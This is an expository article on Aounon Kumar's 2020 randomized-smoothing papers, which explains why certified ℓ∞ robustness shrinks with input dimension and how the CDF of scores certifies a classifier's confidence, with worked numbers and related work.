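# Aounon Kumar's early work on randomized smoothing: how dimension limits certified robustness, and how to certify a classifier's confidence

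## Certifying a label with random noise

Randomized smoothing is a way to prove that a classifier's answer will stay the same when its input changes slightly. The method adds random noise to the input many times, runs an ordinary classifier (the base classifier) on every noisy copy, and returns the most common label. This whole procedure is called the smoothed classifier. A small change to the input barely moves the cloud of noisy copies, so it can shift the vote only a little, and the largest possible shift can be calculated. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gave that calculation the form that most later work uses.

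Aounon Kumar wrote two papers on the method in 2020 with Alexander Levine, Tom Goldstein and Soheil Feizi, all of the University of Maryland. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* examines whether the guarantee extends to other ways of measuring a change, and what happens to it as inputs gain coordinates. *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* examines whether one can guarantee the confidence behind a label as well as the label itself. Both results belong to Kumar's doctoral work in computer science, and the abstract in the university's notice of his thesis defence, *PhD Defense*, covers both. Feizi and Goldstein supervised him, and he graduated in December 2023. His homepage, where the latest news item dates from August 2024, lists him as a postdoctoral research associate at Harvard University, working with Himabindu Lakkaraju.

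### Attacks, broken defences and proofs

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input, usually too small for a person to notice, that makes a classifier give a wrong label. To find one for an image, attackers compute how changing each pixel would affect the loss, the error measure that training reduces. They then change every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the loss, move the image back toward the original if it differs too much, and repeat.

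"Too far" depends on the norm, the rule for measuring the size of a change. Suppose an input has three coordinates, and the first changes by 0.3, the second by 0.4 and the third not at all. The ℓ1 norm adds the sizes of the changes, giving 0.7. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary distance, √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest single change, 0.4. The three norms differ much more on real images. Brightening all 3,072 coordinates of a CIFAR-10 image (a small colour picture from a standard test set) by 1/255, on a scale from 0 to 1, gives a change of 0.004 in ℓ∞, 0.22 in ℓ2 and 12 in ℓ1.

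Early defences were heuristic. They stopped the attacks their designers tried, but this didn't rule out other attacks, and an attacker needs only one that works. The most successful of these defences was adversarial training, which generates adversarial examples during training and adds them to the training set. In *Position*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) describe how attacks and defences followed one another: adversarial training countered single-step attacks, attackers responded with many-step versions, defensive distillation countered those, and attackers then broke distillation too.

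A certificate for a given input is a proof that no change smaller than a certain size, called the certified radius, can alter the label, whatever method the attacker uses. An input without a certificate may still have a stable label. Other certification methods analyze the network layer by layer or solve for the worst input exactly, and in 2019 none of them could handle a network large enough for ImageNet, the standard set of full-sized photographs. Smoothing scales to networks of that size because it only requires running the network, without analyzing its internal structure.

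### From votes to a radius

Cohen and colleagues add Gaussian noise, drawn independently for every coordinate with standard deviation σ. Write p1 for the probability that the base classifier gives its most likely label to a noisy copy, and p2 for the runner-up. Nobody can compute these probabilities exactly for a neural network, so the procedure estimates them:

1. Run the base classifier on 100 noisy copies and take the most frequent label as a guess at the top one.
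2. Run it on 100,000 fresh copies and count the votes for that label.
3. Turn the count into a lower bound on p1 that is wrong with probability at most α = 0.001.
4. If the bound exceeds 1/2, return the label with the ℓ2 radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.326 because a standard normal draw falls below 2.326 99% of the time. Step 2 uses fresh copies because a label that won the first vote partly by luck would seem more probable than it is if the same votes also set the bound. If the first vote picks a label other than the most probable one under noise, that label has a probability of at most 1/2, so the procedure almost always abstains.

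The bound in step 3 is the Clopper-Pearson bound. Given k votes out of n, it is the value of p at which k or more votes would occur with probability exactly α. Software computes it as the α-quantile of a Beta distribution with parameters k and n − k + 1. With 99,000 votes out of 100,000, the bound is about 0.989, only slightly below the observed fraction of 0.99, so little is lost by estimating p instead of knowing it.

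| Lower bound on p1 | Certified ℓ2 radius at σ = 0.25 |
|---|---|
| 0.5 or less | none (abstain) |
| 0.6 | 0.06 |
| 0.9 | 0.32 |
| 0.99 | 0.58 |
| 0.999 | 0.77 |
| 0.99993 (all 100,000 votes agree) | 0.95 |

The last row shows the largest radius that 100,000 votes can certify. If every vote agrees, the bound comes from solving p^100,000 = 0.001, which gives p = 0.99993 and a radius of 0.95, even if the base classifier gives the same label everywhere and the true radius is infinite. A million unanimous votes would raise this limit only to 1.09. The limit is visible in the CIFAR-10 results of Cohen and colleagues at σ = 0.25, where the share of test images with a correct and certified label falls from 25% at radius 0.75 to zero at radius 1.0.

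The full formula, R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p1) − Φ⁻¹(p2)), uses both probabilities. Step 4 replaces p2 with its largest possible value, 1 − p1, which simplifies the formula to σΦ⁻¹(p1). Cohen and colleagues chose this because the votes that the top label loses mostly go to a single rival. When those votes are spread over several labels, the simplified formula gives a smaller radius than necessary. With p1 = 0.6, p2 = 0.1 and σ = 0.25, the full formula gives 0.19, about three times the 0.06 in the table.

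The radius grows in proportion to σ, but more noise makes images harder for the base classifier to recognise. On ImageNet, σ = 0.25 gave 67% accuracy with no attack and 49% certified accuracy at radius 0.5. At σ = 1.00, accuracy with no attack fell to 44%, and 12% of images were certified at radius 3. The base classifier also has to be trained on noisy images. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, ran the standard procedure on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5 and found that this training raised the share of images with a correct, certified label from 8.4% to 63.4%.

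### Why the worst case is a half-space

The radius formula assumes the worst possible base classifier. Suppose an attacker moves the input from x to x + δ. We know from the votes that the base classifier gives the winning label, A, to at least a share p1 of the noisy copies around x, but we don't know where those copies lie. The worst case is the layout of label A that leaves it the smallest share of the copies around x + δ.

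The Neyman-Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about statistical tests, gives the answer. It shows that the best rule for deciding which of two distributions produced a sample depends only on the ratio of their probability densities at that point. In smoothing, the two distributions are the noise cloud around x and the noise cloud around x + δ. Label A's share of the second cloud is smallest when A covers the points where the second density is lowest relative to the first, added in increasing order of that ratio until they make up a share p1 of the first cloud.

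For two Gaussian clouds with the same σ, the ratio at a point z equals exp(δᵀz/σ² + b), where b does not depend on z. The ratio therefore increases along the attack direction δ and is constant in directions perpendicular to it. The points where the ratio is below a given threshold form a half-space whose flat boundary is perpendicular to δ. The worst base classifier assigns label A inside this half-space and another label outside it.

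That reduces the problem to one dimension. The boundary lies σΦ⁻¹(p1) away from x, and after a move of length ‖δ‖, label A keeps a share Φ(Φ⁻¹(p1) − ‖δ‖/σ) of the vote. With σ = 0.25 and p1 = 0.99, the guaranteed share is about 91% after a move of 0.25 and about 63% after a move of 0.5. The certificate ends at a distance of about 0.58, where the guaranteed share falls to one half.

Cohen and colleagues also proved that no larger radius can be certified from p1 and p2 alone, because beyond it the smoothed label changes for some base classifier with the same probabilities. For a two-class linear classifier, the radius is exactly the distance to the decision boundary. For other classifiers it can be much smaller than the true distance. They constructed an example in which the smoothed label never changes anywhere, yet the formula certifies a radius arbitrarily close to zero. Certifying a larger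 radius for a real network requires more information about it than these two probabilities, and the confidence paper uses such information.

### What the votes cost

Certifying one image took Cohen and colleagues 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet, on a single graphics card. Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) calculate in *RRISE* that 50,000 ImageNet images would take over 1,500 GPU-hours at that rate. Predicting a label without a radius takes only 100 copies and 0.15 seconds. The standard procedure has not become faster since. Lin and colleagues measured 123.5 seconds per ImageNet image, and 691 seconds for a small CIFAR-10 network on a Raspberry Pi 4. The runs are independent, so a data centre can spread them over many processors, but a roadside device cannot.

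Some of this computation can be avoided without making the certificate less rigorous. A 2024 method by Vaclav Voracek stops sampling once it has enough votes. In the comparison by Lin and colleagues, it took 24.9 seconds per ImageNet image and certified 56.4% of images at radius zero, compared with 56.5% for the full procedure. Larger reductions in computation have so far come from proving weaker guarantees.

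Park and colleagues train a second network to predict p1 in one pass, then subtract a safety margin that they set using held-out images. On CIFAR-10 they certify 70.3% of images at radius zero, compared with 70.9% when using 10,000 samples. But their main tests allow a 25% chance that the bound fails, while Cohen and colleagues allowed 0.1%. The guarantee also assumes that new inputs resemble the held-out images, which may not be true of an image that an attacker has already altered.

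Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) address that last problem in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*. They assume only that the unaltered input resembles the calibration data, and they bound how often a test that uses one model call approves an input whose label an attack has flipped. The bound, 5% in their ImageNet experiment, holds on average over inputs but not necessarily for any particular one. At a radius of 0.14, the test certified 56% of images, while ordinary smoothing certified 70% with 2,000 model calls. Choosing the label by vote takes another 50 calls, so the full procedure uses about 39 times fewer calls than ordinary smoothing.

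Lin and colleagues' method takes 10.8 seconds per ImageNet image, and its certificates are hard to believe. It treats the network as linear near the input and samples from a simplified distribution instead of from the network. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, without noise training, it certifies 75.2% of images at radius 1.0, which requires p1 to be at least 0.977. But in their tests at the same noise level, also without noise training, the ordinary vote certified no images at that radius. If p1 were that high for three quarters of the images, 100,000 votes would have shown it. The error probably comes from the linear approximation, which is meant for small noise, but a typical noise vector at σ = 0.5 on CIFAR-10 has an ℓ2 length of about 28.

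### What a certificate leaves open

A certificate covers only the smoothed classifier, so someone who certifies the vote and then deploys the unsmoothed network because it is faster has no guarantee. Each certificate also has a probability of up to α of being false. At α = 0.001, up to 50 of 50,000 certificates could be false on average. An attacker who stays inside the radius can still push the vote close to even, so that a system sampling only a few noisy copies has to abstain.

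Cullen and colleagues go further and argue that certified robustness, as researchers now present it, may amount to "security theater". Their main point is that a certificate doesn't show that a label is correct or that the input is clean. A classifier that gives every input the same label with probability 0.75 is useless, yet it receives a certificate on every input. An adversarial example can also receive one. They add that publishing radii helps attackers by showing them where not to search, and they recommend that only trusted users see the radii.

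The point about adversarial examples is right, but it applies to fewer cases than it seems to. If the input that arrives has a certified radius of 0.58 and the attacker moved it by less than that, the original input lies within the radius and would have received the same label. The certificate therefore rules out that this attacker changed the label, and Cullen and colleagues accept this for attackers with a known limit. The classifier may still have been wrong about the original input, or the attacker may have moved it further than anyone assumed. Cullen and colleagues also agree that partial protection is better than none, but they worry that people who hear the word "guarantee" will drop their other precautions.

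Their objection about norms is harder to answer. A rotated image can be far from the original in every ℓp norm and look almost the same to a person. A certificate in one norm may also guarantee little in another. For example, an ℓ2 radius of 0.58 on a CIFAR-10 image covers changes to every coordinate at once only up to 0.0105 each, fewer than three brightness steps out of 255. The obvious remedy is to pick noise that suits the norm. Cohen and colleagues had shown that Gaussian noise fits ℓ2 exactly, and they suspected that other distributions, not yet found, would do the same for other ℓp norms.

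## Choosing the noise, and how dimension limits the radius

For some norms, changing the noise increases the share of images that can be certified. In *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020) drew noise uniformly from a cube and certified 70% of CIFAR-10 images at an ℓ1 radius of 0.5, compared with 61% for the best earlier noise. Many people hoped for a similar improvement in ℓ∞, which is the easiest norm to interpret because it limits the change to each pixel separately. Kumar uses 8/255 as an example of such a limit in *Research Statement*.

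Kumar and colleagues proved that this hope fails for i.i.d. noise, in which every coordinate gets an independent draw from the same distribution. Their result applies to label-probability certificates, whose only information about the base classifier is p1 and p2. For any p above 2, the largest ℓp radius that such a certificate can guarantee shrinks at least as fast as 1/d^(1/2 − 1/p), or 1/√d for ℓ∞, when σ, p1 and p2 stay fixed. Gaussian noise already achieves this rate, so a better choice of i.i.d. noise can improve the radius by at most a constant factor.

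### Converting the Gaussian radius

An ℓ2 certificate also guarantees something in every other norm. Adding ε to each of d coordinates makes a change of size ε in ℓ∞ and √d·ε in ℓ2, and no other change with the same ℓ∞ size is longer. A certified ℓ2 radius R therefore covers every change up to R/√d in ℓ∞. For general p ≥ 2 the ℓ2 length of a change is at most d^(1/2 − 1/p) times its ℓp length, so the converted radius is

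R_p = σ/(2d^(1/2 − 1/p)) · (Φ⁻¹(p1) − Φ⁻¹(p2)).

The earlier example, with σ = 0.25, p1 = 0.99 and two classes, gave a radius of 0.58. Dividing this by √d gives the ℓ∞ radius. On CIFAR-10, √d is 55.4 and the ℓ∞ radius is 2.7/255. On ImageNet, √d is 388 and the ℓ∞ radius is 0.0015, or 0.4/255, which is less than one brightness step. The radius shrinks less for smaller p. In ℓ4, the divisor is d^(1/4), and the CIFAR-10 radius is 0.078.

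For Gaussian noise, this conversion gives the largest ℓp radius that can be certified from p1 and p2. The ℓ2 limit that Cohen and colleagues proved applies in every direction, including an equal change to all coordinates. Such a change has ℓ2 length R when its ℓp size is R_p. Only a different smoothing distribution could give a larger radius.

### The ceiling for i.i.d. noise

Theorem 1 of the paper puts a ceiling on what any such distribution can do. If the noise has standard deviation σ in each coordinate, no label-probability certificate can guarantee an ℓp radius larger than

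σ/(2√2 · d^(1/2 − 1/p)) · (1/√(1 − p1) + 1/√p2).

The proof constructs a base classifier that has the required p1 and p2 and whose smoothed label changes within that distance.

1. Add up the noise in all d coordinates and call the total S. Variances of independent draws add, so S has variance dσ² and standard deviation σ√d.
2. Build a base classifier that looks only at the sum of the input's coordinates. It returns label A when that sum exceeds the sum for x by at most s1, and label B when the excess is s2 or more. Other labels fill any gap. Choose s1 so that A has probability p1 under noise, and s2 so that B has probability p2.
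3. Bound the two thresholds. Chebyshev's inequality limits the probability that S lies at least t from zero to dσ²/t². Because the noise is symmetric, at most half of that probability lies on the positive side. Setting the half equal to 1 − p1 gives s1 ≤ σ√d/√(2(1 − p1)), and setting it equal to p2 gives s2 ≤ σ√d/√(2p2).
4. Add the same ε to every coordinate of x. This moves the sum by dε. Label A now needs S to be at most s1 − dε, and label B needs S to be at least s2 − dε. By symmetry, B becomes at least as probable as A once dε reaches (s1 + s2)/2.
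5. Insert the bounds from step 3 and divide by d to get the ε that suffices. The ℓp size of the change is ε·d^(1/p), which gives the formula above.

Dimension enters through steps 1 and 4. The attack moves the sum by dε, while the noise in the sum grows only as √d because positive and negative draws mostly cancel. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.25, S has a standard deviation of 13.9. At p1 = 0.99 with two classes, the threshold is at most 98 by Chebyshev's inequality. Dividing by the 3,072 coordinates gives at most 0.032 per coordinate, or 8.1/255.

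The theorem has five assumptions:

- The noise is i.i.d. across coordinates. The proof needs this only for the variance of the sum, and uncorrelated coordinates with the same σ would give the same variance.
- The noise is symmetric around zero. This allows the halving in step 3 and the comparison in step 4.
- Its variance is finite. For Cauchy noise, whose variance is infinite, the formula gives no ceiling.
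- Its support is continuous, so that thresholds can match p1 and p2 exactly.
- p1 is at least 1/2, which places both thresholds at or above zero.

Chebyshev's inequality holds for every distribution with a given variance, so it is loose for most of them. By the central limit theorem, a sum of thousands of independent draws is usually close to normal. For i.i.d. noise whose shape stays the same as d grows, s1 therefore approaches σ√d·Φ⁻¹(p1), and s2 approaches −σ√d·Φ⁻¹(p2). Substituting these values into step 4 gives exactly the converted Gaussian radius. In high dimensions, such noise can therefore do almost no better than Gaussian noise in ℓ∞ at the same σ, p1 and p2. Theorem 1 allows a larger radius because it also covers distributions whose shape changes with d, such as noise that is nearly always tiny and very rarely enormous.

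### A tighter ceiling for familiar noise

Theorem 2 covers the generalized Gaussian family, whose density is proportional to exp(−(|z|/b)^q). With q = 1 this is Laplace noise, with q = 2 it is Gaussian, and as q grows it approaches uniform noise on an interval. The proof uses the same classifier and the same shift, but replaces Chebyshev's inequality with a Chernoff bound. A Chernoff bound uses the average of exp(λS) instead of the average of S², and it shows that large values of S become exponentially rare. The thresholds then grow much more slowly as p1 approaches 1, and the ceiling becomes

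2σ/d^(1/2 − 1/p) · (√ln(1/(1 − p1)) + √ln(1/p2)).

The theorem also requires 1 − p1 and p2 to exceed e^(−d/4). On CIFAR-10 that threshold is below 10^(−300), so the condition never matters in practice.

The table gives the ℓ∞ values for two classes and σ = 0.25, in brightness steps of 1/255.

| Input | p1 | Gaussian certificate | Theorem 1 ceiling | Theorem 2 ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 2.6 | 7.0 |
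| CIFAR-10 | 0.99 | 2.7 | 8.1 | 9.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.999 | 3.6 | 25.7 | 12.1 |
| ImageNet | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| ImageNet | 0.99 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| ImageNet | 0.999 | 0.5 | 3.7 | 1.7 |

Theorem 2 gives a lower ceiling than Theorem 1 only when p1 exceeds about 0.994. Below that, Theorem 1 is tighter, even for Gaussian or Laplace noise. As p1 approaches 1, the ratio of the Theorem 1 ceiling to the Gaussian certificate grows without limit, but the ratio for Theorem 2 approaches 2√2, about 2.8. This is the sense in which Kumar and colleagues call Gaussian smoothing the best possible within the family, up to a constant factor. At about the same time, Blum, Dick and colleagues used a different proof to reach a similar conclusion about the division by √d in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (2020).

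### Uniform noise in a cube or an ℓ1 ball

Two more theorems cover noise confined to a bounded region. In Theorem 4 the region is a cube, and each coordinate of the noise is uniform between −b and b. The upper limit on the certified radius is 2b/d^(1 − 1/p). In ℓ∞ this is 2b/d, which falls as 1/d instead of 1/√d.

The ceiling comes from how little the noise cubes overlap after a shift. If every coordinate shifts by 2b/d, the old and new cubes overlap in 1 − 1/d of their width along each axis, so they share (1 − 1/d)^d of their volume, which is always below 1/e, or about 37%. Suppose a base classifier returns label A inside the cube around x and label B everywhere outside it. All the votes at x go to A, but after the shift A keeps at most 37% of them. The ceiling therefore applies even when p1 is exactly 1, because votes from inside a cube give no information about points outside it.

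Whether cube noise is a good choice depends on the norm. Its standard deviation is σ = b/√3, so σ = 0.25 corresponds to b = 0.43. The ℓ∞ ceiling on CIFAR-10 is then 0.07/255, about 37 times smaller than the Gaussian certificate at p1 = 0.99. In ℓ1, the exponent 1 − 1/p is zero, so the ceiling is 2b in any dimension, which is consistent with the good ℓ1 results of Yang and colleagues.

Theorem 5 replaces the cube with an ℓ1 ball: the noise is uniform over vectors whose absolute coordinates sum to at most b. The attack changes a single coordinate by 2b/d, which has the same size in every ℓp norm. The old and new balls overlap in a smaller ℓ1 ball of radius b − b/d, so the shared fraction of their volume is again (1 − 1/d)^d. The ceiling on the certified radius is 2b/d for every p.

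In the abstract, Kumar and colleagues describe this as an even worse dependence on d than that of i.i.d. noise. That is true at fixed b, but the comparison is unfair because the noise in each coordinate then shrinks as d grows, and the radius shrinks with it. The following calculation is not in the paper. The variance of one coordinate is 2b²/((d + 1)(d + 2)), so σ is about √2·b/d. If b instead grows in proportion to d, the ceiling 2b/d is about √2σ in every dimension. On CIFAR-10, holding σ at 0.25 requires b to be about 543, which gives a ceiling of about 0.35, or 90/255.

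At equal σ, then, Theorem 5 caps the radius but does not establish any dependence on dimension. In ℓ2, ℓ1-ball noise can't certify more than √2σ at any p1, while Gaussian noise does once p1 passes about 0.92. In ℓ∞, the cap of 90/255 is too high to matter, but the argument behind Theorem 1 gives a lower one. Coordinates drawn from an ℓ1 ball aren't independent, but they are symmetric and uncorrelated, so their sum still has variance dσ², and the cap of 8.1/255 at p1 = 0.99 applies to this noise too.

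### Does higher resolution help?

All these upper limits on the radius depend on p1 as well as on σ and d, so a higher p1 would raise them. Some noise shape might give a higher p1 at the same σ because the base classifier handles it better, or p1 might rise with resolution. Kumar and colleagues tested both with a ResNet-110, a 110-layer image network, on 500 CIFAR-10 test images, using 100,000 noisy copies of each.

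At a given σ, the shape of the noise made almost no difference to p1 among the distributions tested. This rules out the first way around the limit for those distributions, and it supports using σ to measure how much the noise reduces accuracy.

To examine the effect of dimension, they rescaled CIFAR-10 images to three resolutions and tested each at four noise levels. They present the results as validating the theory that the certifiable radius falls as d grows. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the median image got no certificate in six of the twelve settings.

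The theory assumes that σ and p1 stay fixed, but Cohen and colleagues showed that higher resolution can allow a larger value of either. Suppose a classifier works on small images, and their width and height are then doubled. A classifier for the large images can average each 2 × 2 block of pixels and pass the result to the old classifier. Averaging four independent Gaussian draws halves the standard deviation, so the large images can take twice the noise with the same p1, and their ℓ2 radius doubles. Converting this to an ℓ∞ radius means dividing by √d, which has also doubled because there are four times as many coordinates, so the ℓ∞ radius is unchanged. If σ stays fixed instead, averaging halves the noise that reaches the old classifier, and p1 rises.

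This works because enlarging an image adds no information. ImageNet photographs, however, contain finer detail than CIFAR-10 images, and the classifier has to choose among 1,000 labels instead of 10. Cohen and colleagues' published accuracies allow a rough comparison at σ = 0.25. On CIFAR-10, 61% of images have a correct label certified at an ℓ2 radius of 0.25 and 42% at 0.5, so half reach about 0.40. On ImageNet the share is 67% at radius zero and 49% at 0.5, so half reach about 0.47. In ℓ∞ those radii are 1.8/255 and 0.3/255. The radius falls by a factor of about six, compared with the seven expected from √d alone, so the extra resolution offset very little of the loss between these two datasets.

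The alternative is to add more noise. Certifying a radius of 8/255 at p1 = 0.99 requires Gaussian noise with σ of about 0.75 on CIFAR-10 and about 5.2 on ImageNet, though pixel values run only from 0 to 1. ImageNet accuracy with no attack had already fallen to 44% at σ = 1.00. Even a distribution that achieved the upper bound in Theorem 1, if one exists, would need σ of about 1.7 on ImageNet.

### What the impossibility result means

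By Theorem 1, for any smoothing distribution that meets the assumptions and any p1 and p2, there is a base classifier with those probabilities whose smoothed label changes just beyond the ceiling on the radius. A label-probability certificate must be valid for every base classifier that fits the votes, including that one, so it can't guarantee a radius above the ceiling.

An attacker may still be unable to change the label of a particular network at that distance. The classifier in the proof depends only on the sum of all the coordinates, which for an image is roughly its total brightness. A network that recognises birds and trucks presumably relies on other things, so brightening every pixel by 8/255 may not affect it. The certified radius can be far smaller than the distance needed to change the label, as in the earlier example by Cohen and colleagues, where the smoothed label never changes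 but the certified radius is close to zero. An ImageNet certificate of 0.4/255 therefore reflects how little can be inferred from the votes and does not measure the network's weakness.

So the limit applies to proofs that use only p1 and p2. With more information about the base classifier, one can rule out the bad classifier and may be able to certify a larger radius. *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (2022) explores this possibility.

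Kumar's summaries differ on how general the theorem is. The research statement describes the 1/√d decay in ℓ∞ as holding for any smoothing distribution, which is broader than what Theorem 1 proves. The abstract of Kumar's dissertation, *Extending the Scope of Provable Adversarial Robustness in Machine Learning*, includes the condition that the noise be independent and identically distributed across coordinates. The broader wording is closer to what Yang and colleagues proved separately in the same year.

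Kumar and colleagues' theorems assume the same noise for every input, so they close the paper by proposing noise that depends on the input. The separate proof by Yang and colleagues lets the smoothing distribution vary arbitrarily from one input to the next and still gives the same rate for label-probability certificates. Input-dependent noise is also harder to certify, because the proof has to compare two noise distributions of different widths. Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2021), in *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing*, showed that in high dimensions the noise level may change only very slowly between neighbouring inputs, and that earlier methods of this kind had no valid guarantee. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) avoids this problem by keeping the noise level constant throughout each certified region. This improves the trade-off between accuracy and radius,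 but Theorem 1 still applies within each region when the noise is i.i.d.

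## Certifying the confidence behind a label

A vote records only which label won on each noisy copy. If a base classifier gives "cat" a score of 0.51 on every copy, "cat" wins all the votes, just as it would with a score of 0.99. With 100,000 copies at σ = 0.25, both cases get the largest available radius, 0.95. In *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing*, Kumar and colleagues also certify the scores, by computing a distance within which the smoothed classifier's confidence provably stays above a chosen value.

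An attacker may want to change a classifier's confidence without changing its label. Such an attack could make a lender that sets interest rates by predicted risk lose money, and checking accuracy wouldn't reveal it. Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*, attacked an ordinary ResNet-50 for ImageNet this way. Changes to the images of at most 2/255 increased the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 3.7 to 47.2 percentage points, while every predicted label stayed the same.

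### Average score and average margin

Kumar and colleagues use two measures of confidence. The average score of a label is the mean of the base classifier's confidence scores for it over the noisy copies, and lies between 0 and 1. The average margin is one label's average score minus another's, so it lies between −1 and 1.

If there are only two labels and their scores add up to 1, the measures are equivalent, so an average score of 0.73 means a margin of 0.46. With more labels they can differ a lot. A label that averages 0.45 when its nearest rival averages 0.15 has a clear lead, even though its score is below one half. Certifying that the margin over every rival stays above zero also certifies the label. One can cover all rivals at once by subtracting the highest rival score from the label's score on each copy and averaging the differences. This average never exceeds the true margin, so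 a lower bound on the average is also a lower bound on the margin.

The average score is easier to interpret, but Kumar and colleagues found that margins often vary less from copy to copy, which gives stronger certificates. With either measure, the deployed system has to return the label with the highest average score, which sometimes differs from the label with the most votes.

### The bound from the average alone

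Theorem 1 of the paper is the baseline, and its only information about the base classifier is the average. Suppose scores lie between a and b and their average at x is μ. Rescale the average to p = (μ − a)/(b − a). After a change of ℓ2 length r, the average is at least

a + (b − a) · Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ).

If every score is 0 or 1, the average is the share of votes, and the bound reduces to the voting formula. The worst case is still a half-space, now with score b inside it and score a outside. This makes the bound pessimistic for real scores. An average of 0.73 could come from 27% of the copies scoring 0 and the rest scoring 1, and the bound covers that case even if hardly any copy scored below 0.4.

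### The bound from the whole distribution

Theorem 2 uses the distribution of the scores, which the samples reveal anyway. Choose thresholds s1 < s2 < … < sn between a and b, and let pi be the probability under noise that the score is at least si. With s0 = a, the average after a change of length r is at least

a + Σ (si − si−1) · Φ(Φ⁻¹(pi) − r/σ).

The proof turns each threshold into a vote.

1. For a threshold si, ask of each noisy copy whether its score is at least si. At x, a share pi of the copies pass.
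2. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, the share that pass after the change is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(pi) − r/σ), exactly as for a label.
3. A copy's score is at least the highest threshold it passes. One can build up that threshold by starting at a and adding the step si − si−1 for every threshold passed.
4. Average over the copies. Each step then counts in proportion to the share of copies that pass its threshold, and step 2 bounds that share from below.

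Each worst case is a half-space whose boundary is perpendicular to the attack, and these half-spaces fit inside one another, so all the worst cases can occur together. The worst base classifier is therefore a step function that decreases in the direction of the attack. Because such a classifier exists, no better bound is possible from the same probabilities.

In an example with σ = 0.25, a label's score is 0.8 on 70% of the noisy copies, 0.6 on 25%, 0.4 on 4.9% and 0 on 0.1%, which averages to 0.73. The calculation below is for distance 0.25 and ignores sampling error.

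| Threshold | Share passing at x | Guaranteed share at distance 0.25 | Step | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.999 | 0.982 | 0.4 | 0.393 |
| 0.6 | 0.950 | 0.740 | 0.2 | 0.148 |
| 0.8 | 0.700 | 0.317 | 0.2 | 0.063 |

The contributions add up to a guarantee of 0.60, compared with 0.35 for the baseline. At distance 0.5, the CDF bound guarantees 0.43 and the baseline 0.08. The CDF bound guarantees that the average stays above 0.5 for changes of up to about 0.41, compared with about 0.15 for the baseline. Most of the difference comes from the lowest threshold. Nearly every copy scores at least 0.4, so an attacker has to move the input a long way before many copies can score below 0.4.

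### Computing the certificate

The procedure needs the same noisy copies as voting, but keeps the scores:

1. Run the base classifier on m noisy copies and record the score, or the margin, on each.
2. Sort the scores and place the thresholds so that equal numbers of scores fall between neighbouring thresholds. Evenly spaced thresholds would leave many intervals empty.
3. For each threshold, find the share of copies that pass and subtract √(ln(2/α)/(2m)) to allow for sampling error.
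4. Put the reduced shares into Theorem 2. The bound falls as r grows, so a binary search finds the largest r at which it still exceeds the chosen confidence.

The allowance in step 3 comes from the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality, which limits how far the measured CDF can lie from the true one at any point. The inequality holds for every threshold at once, so the same samples can both set the thresholds and estimate the shares. Voting, by contrast, needs fresh copies for its second stage.

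This convenience substantially reduces the certified radius when the classifier is confident. With m = 100,000 and α = 0.001, the allowance is 0.0062, so no estimated probability can exceed about 0.994. At σ = 0.25, even if every copy scores 1, the average can be certified above 0.5 only up to a distance of 0.63, compared with 0.95 for the vote. At distance 0.25 in the worked example, sampling error lowers the guaranteed average from 0.60 to 0.58. It also lowers the radius from 0.41 to 0.34.

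To get larger radii, one could fix the thresholds in advance and compute for each one the Clopper-Pearson bound that voting uses. With 1,000 thresholds, keeping the total failure probability at 0.001 means each bound may fail with probability at most one in a million. Unanimous copies would then give a probability of 0.99986 and a radius of about 0.91.

### Tests on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Kumar and colleagues tested both bounds on networks that Cohen and colleagues had trained on noisy images, a ResNet-110 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet. They used noise levels of 0.25 and 0.50, with α = 0.001 and 100,000 noisy copies of each image. The commands published with their code select every 20th CIFAR-10 image and every 100th ImageNet image, or 500 from each dataset. They computed the confidence that each bound could guarantee at a fixed radius, rather than searching for a radius.

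Kumar and colleagues plot the share of images certified above a given confidence at each radius. The CDF bound did better than the baseline on both datasets, and they describe the gain in radius as significant. The best noise level depended on the radius. More noise makes the bound fall more slowly with distance, but it also makes the scores vary more between noisy copies of an image. Lower noise is therefore better for small radii.

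They also compared each image's voting radius with its confidence score and found only a weak correlation. Many images had a large radius and a low score, or the reverse, so the radius is a poor substitute for the score. A reviewer thought the same plot did show a correlation. The two descriptions can both be right, since a weak correlation leaves many exceptions.

### Averaging scores or counting votes

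NeurIPS accepted the paper by Kumar and colleagues and published its four reviews. In the most detailed one, the reviewer welcomed the CDF bound but questioned the reasons for averaging scores at all. In *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) had already defined a smoothed classifier that averages scores. They needed it to find adversarial examples, because a vote changes in jumps and gives an attack no useful gradient, but they still certified the vote. At an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, training on those examples raised the share of CIFAR-10 images certified with the correct label from 43% to 58%.

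Their appendix also contains most of Theorem 1. It shows that for scores between 0 and 1 and σ = 1, Φ⁻¹ of the average score changes by at most 1 per unit of ℓ2 distance. Rescaling the scores to that range and the distance by σ, then applying Φ to both sides, gives the baseline formula. Theorem 2 doesn't follow this way from the average alone. It uses the full CDF, which the meta-review gave as the reason for accepting Kumar and colleagues' paper.

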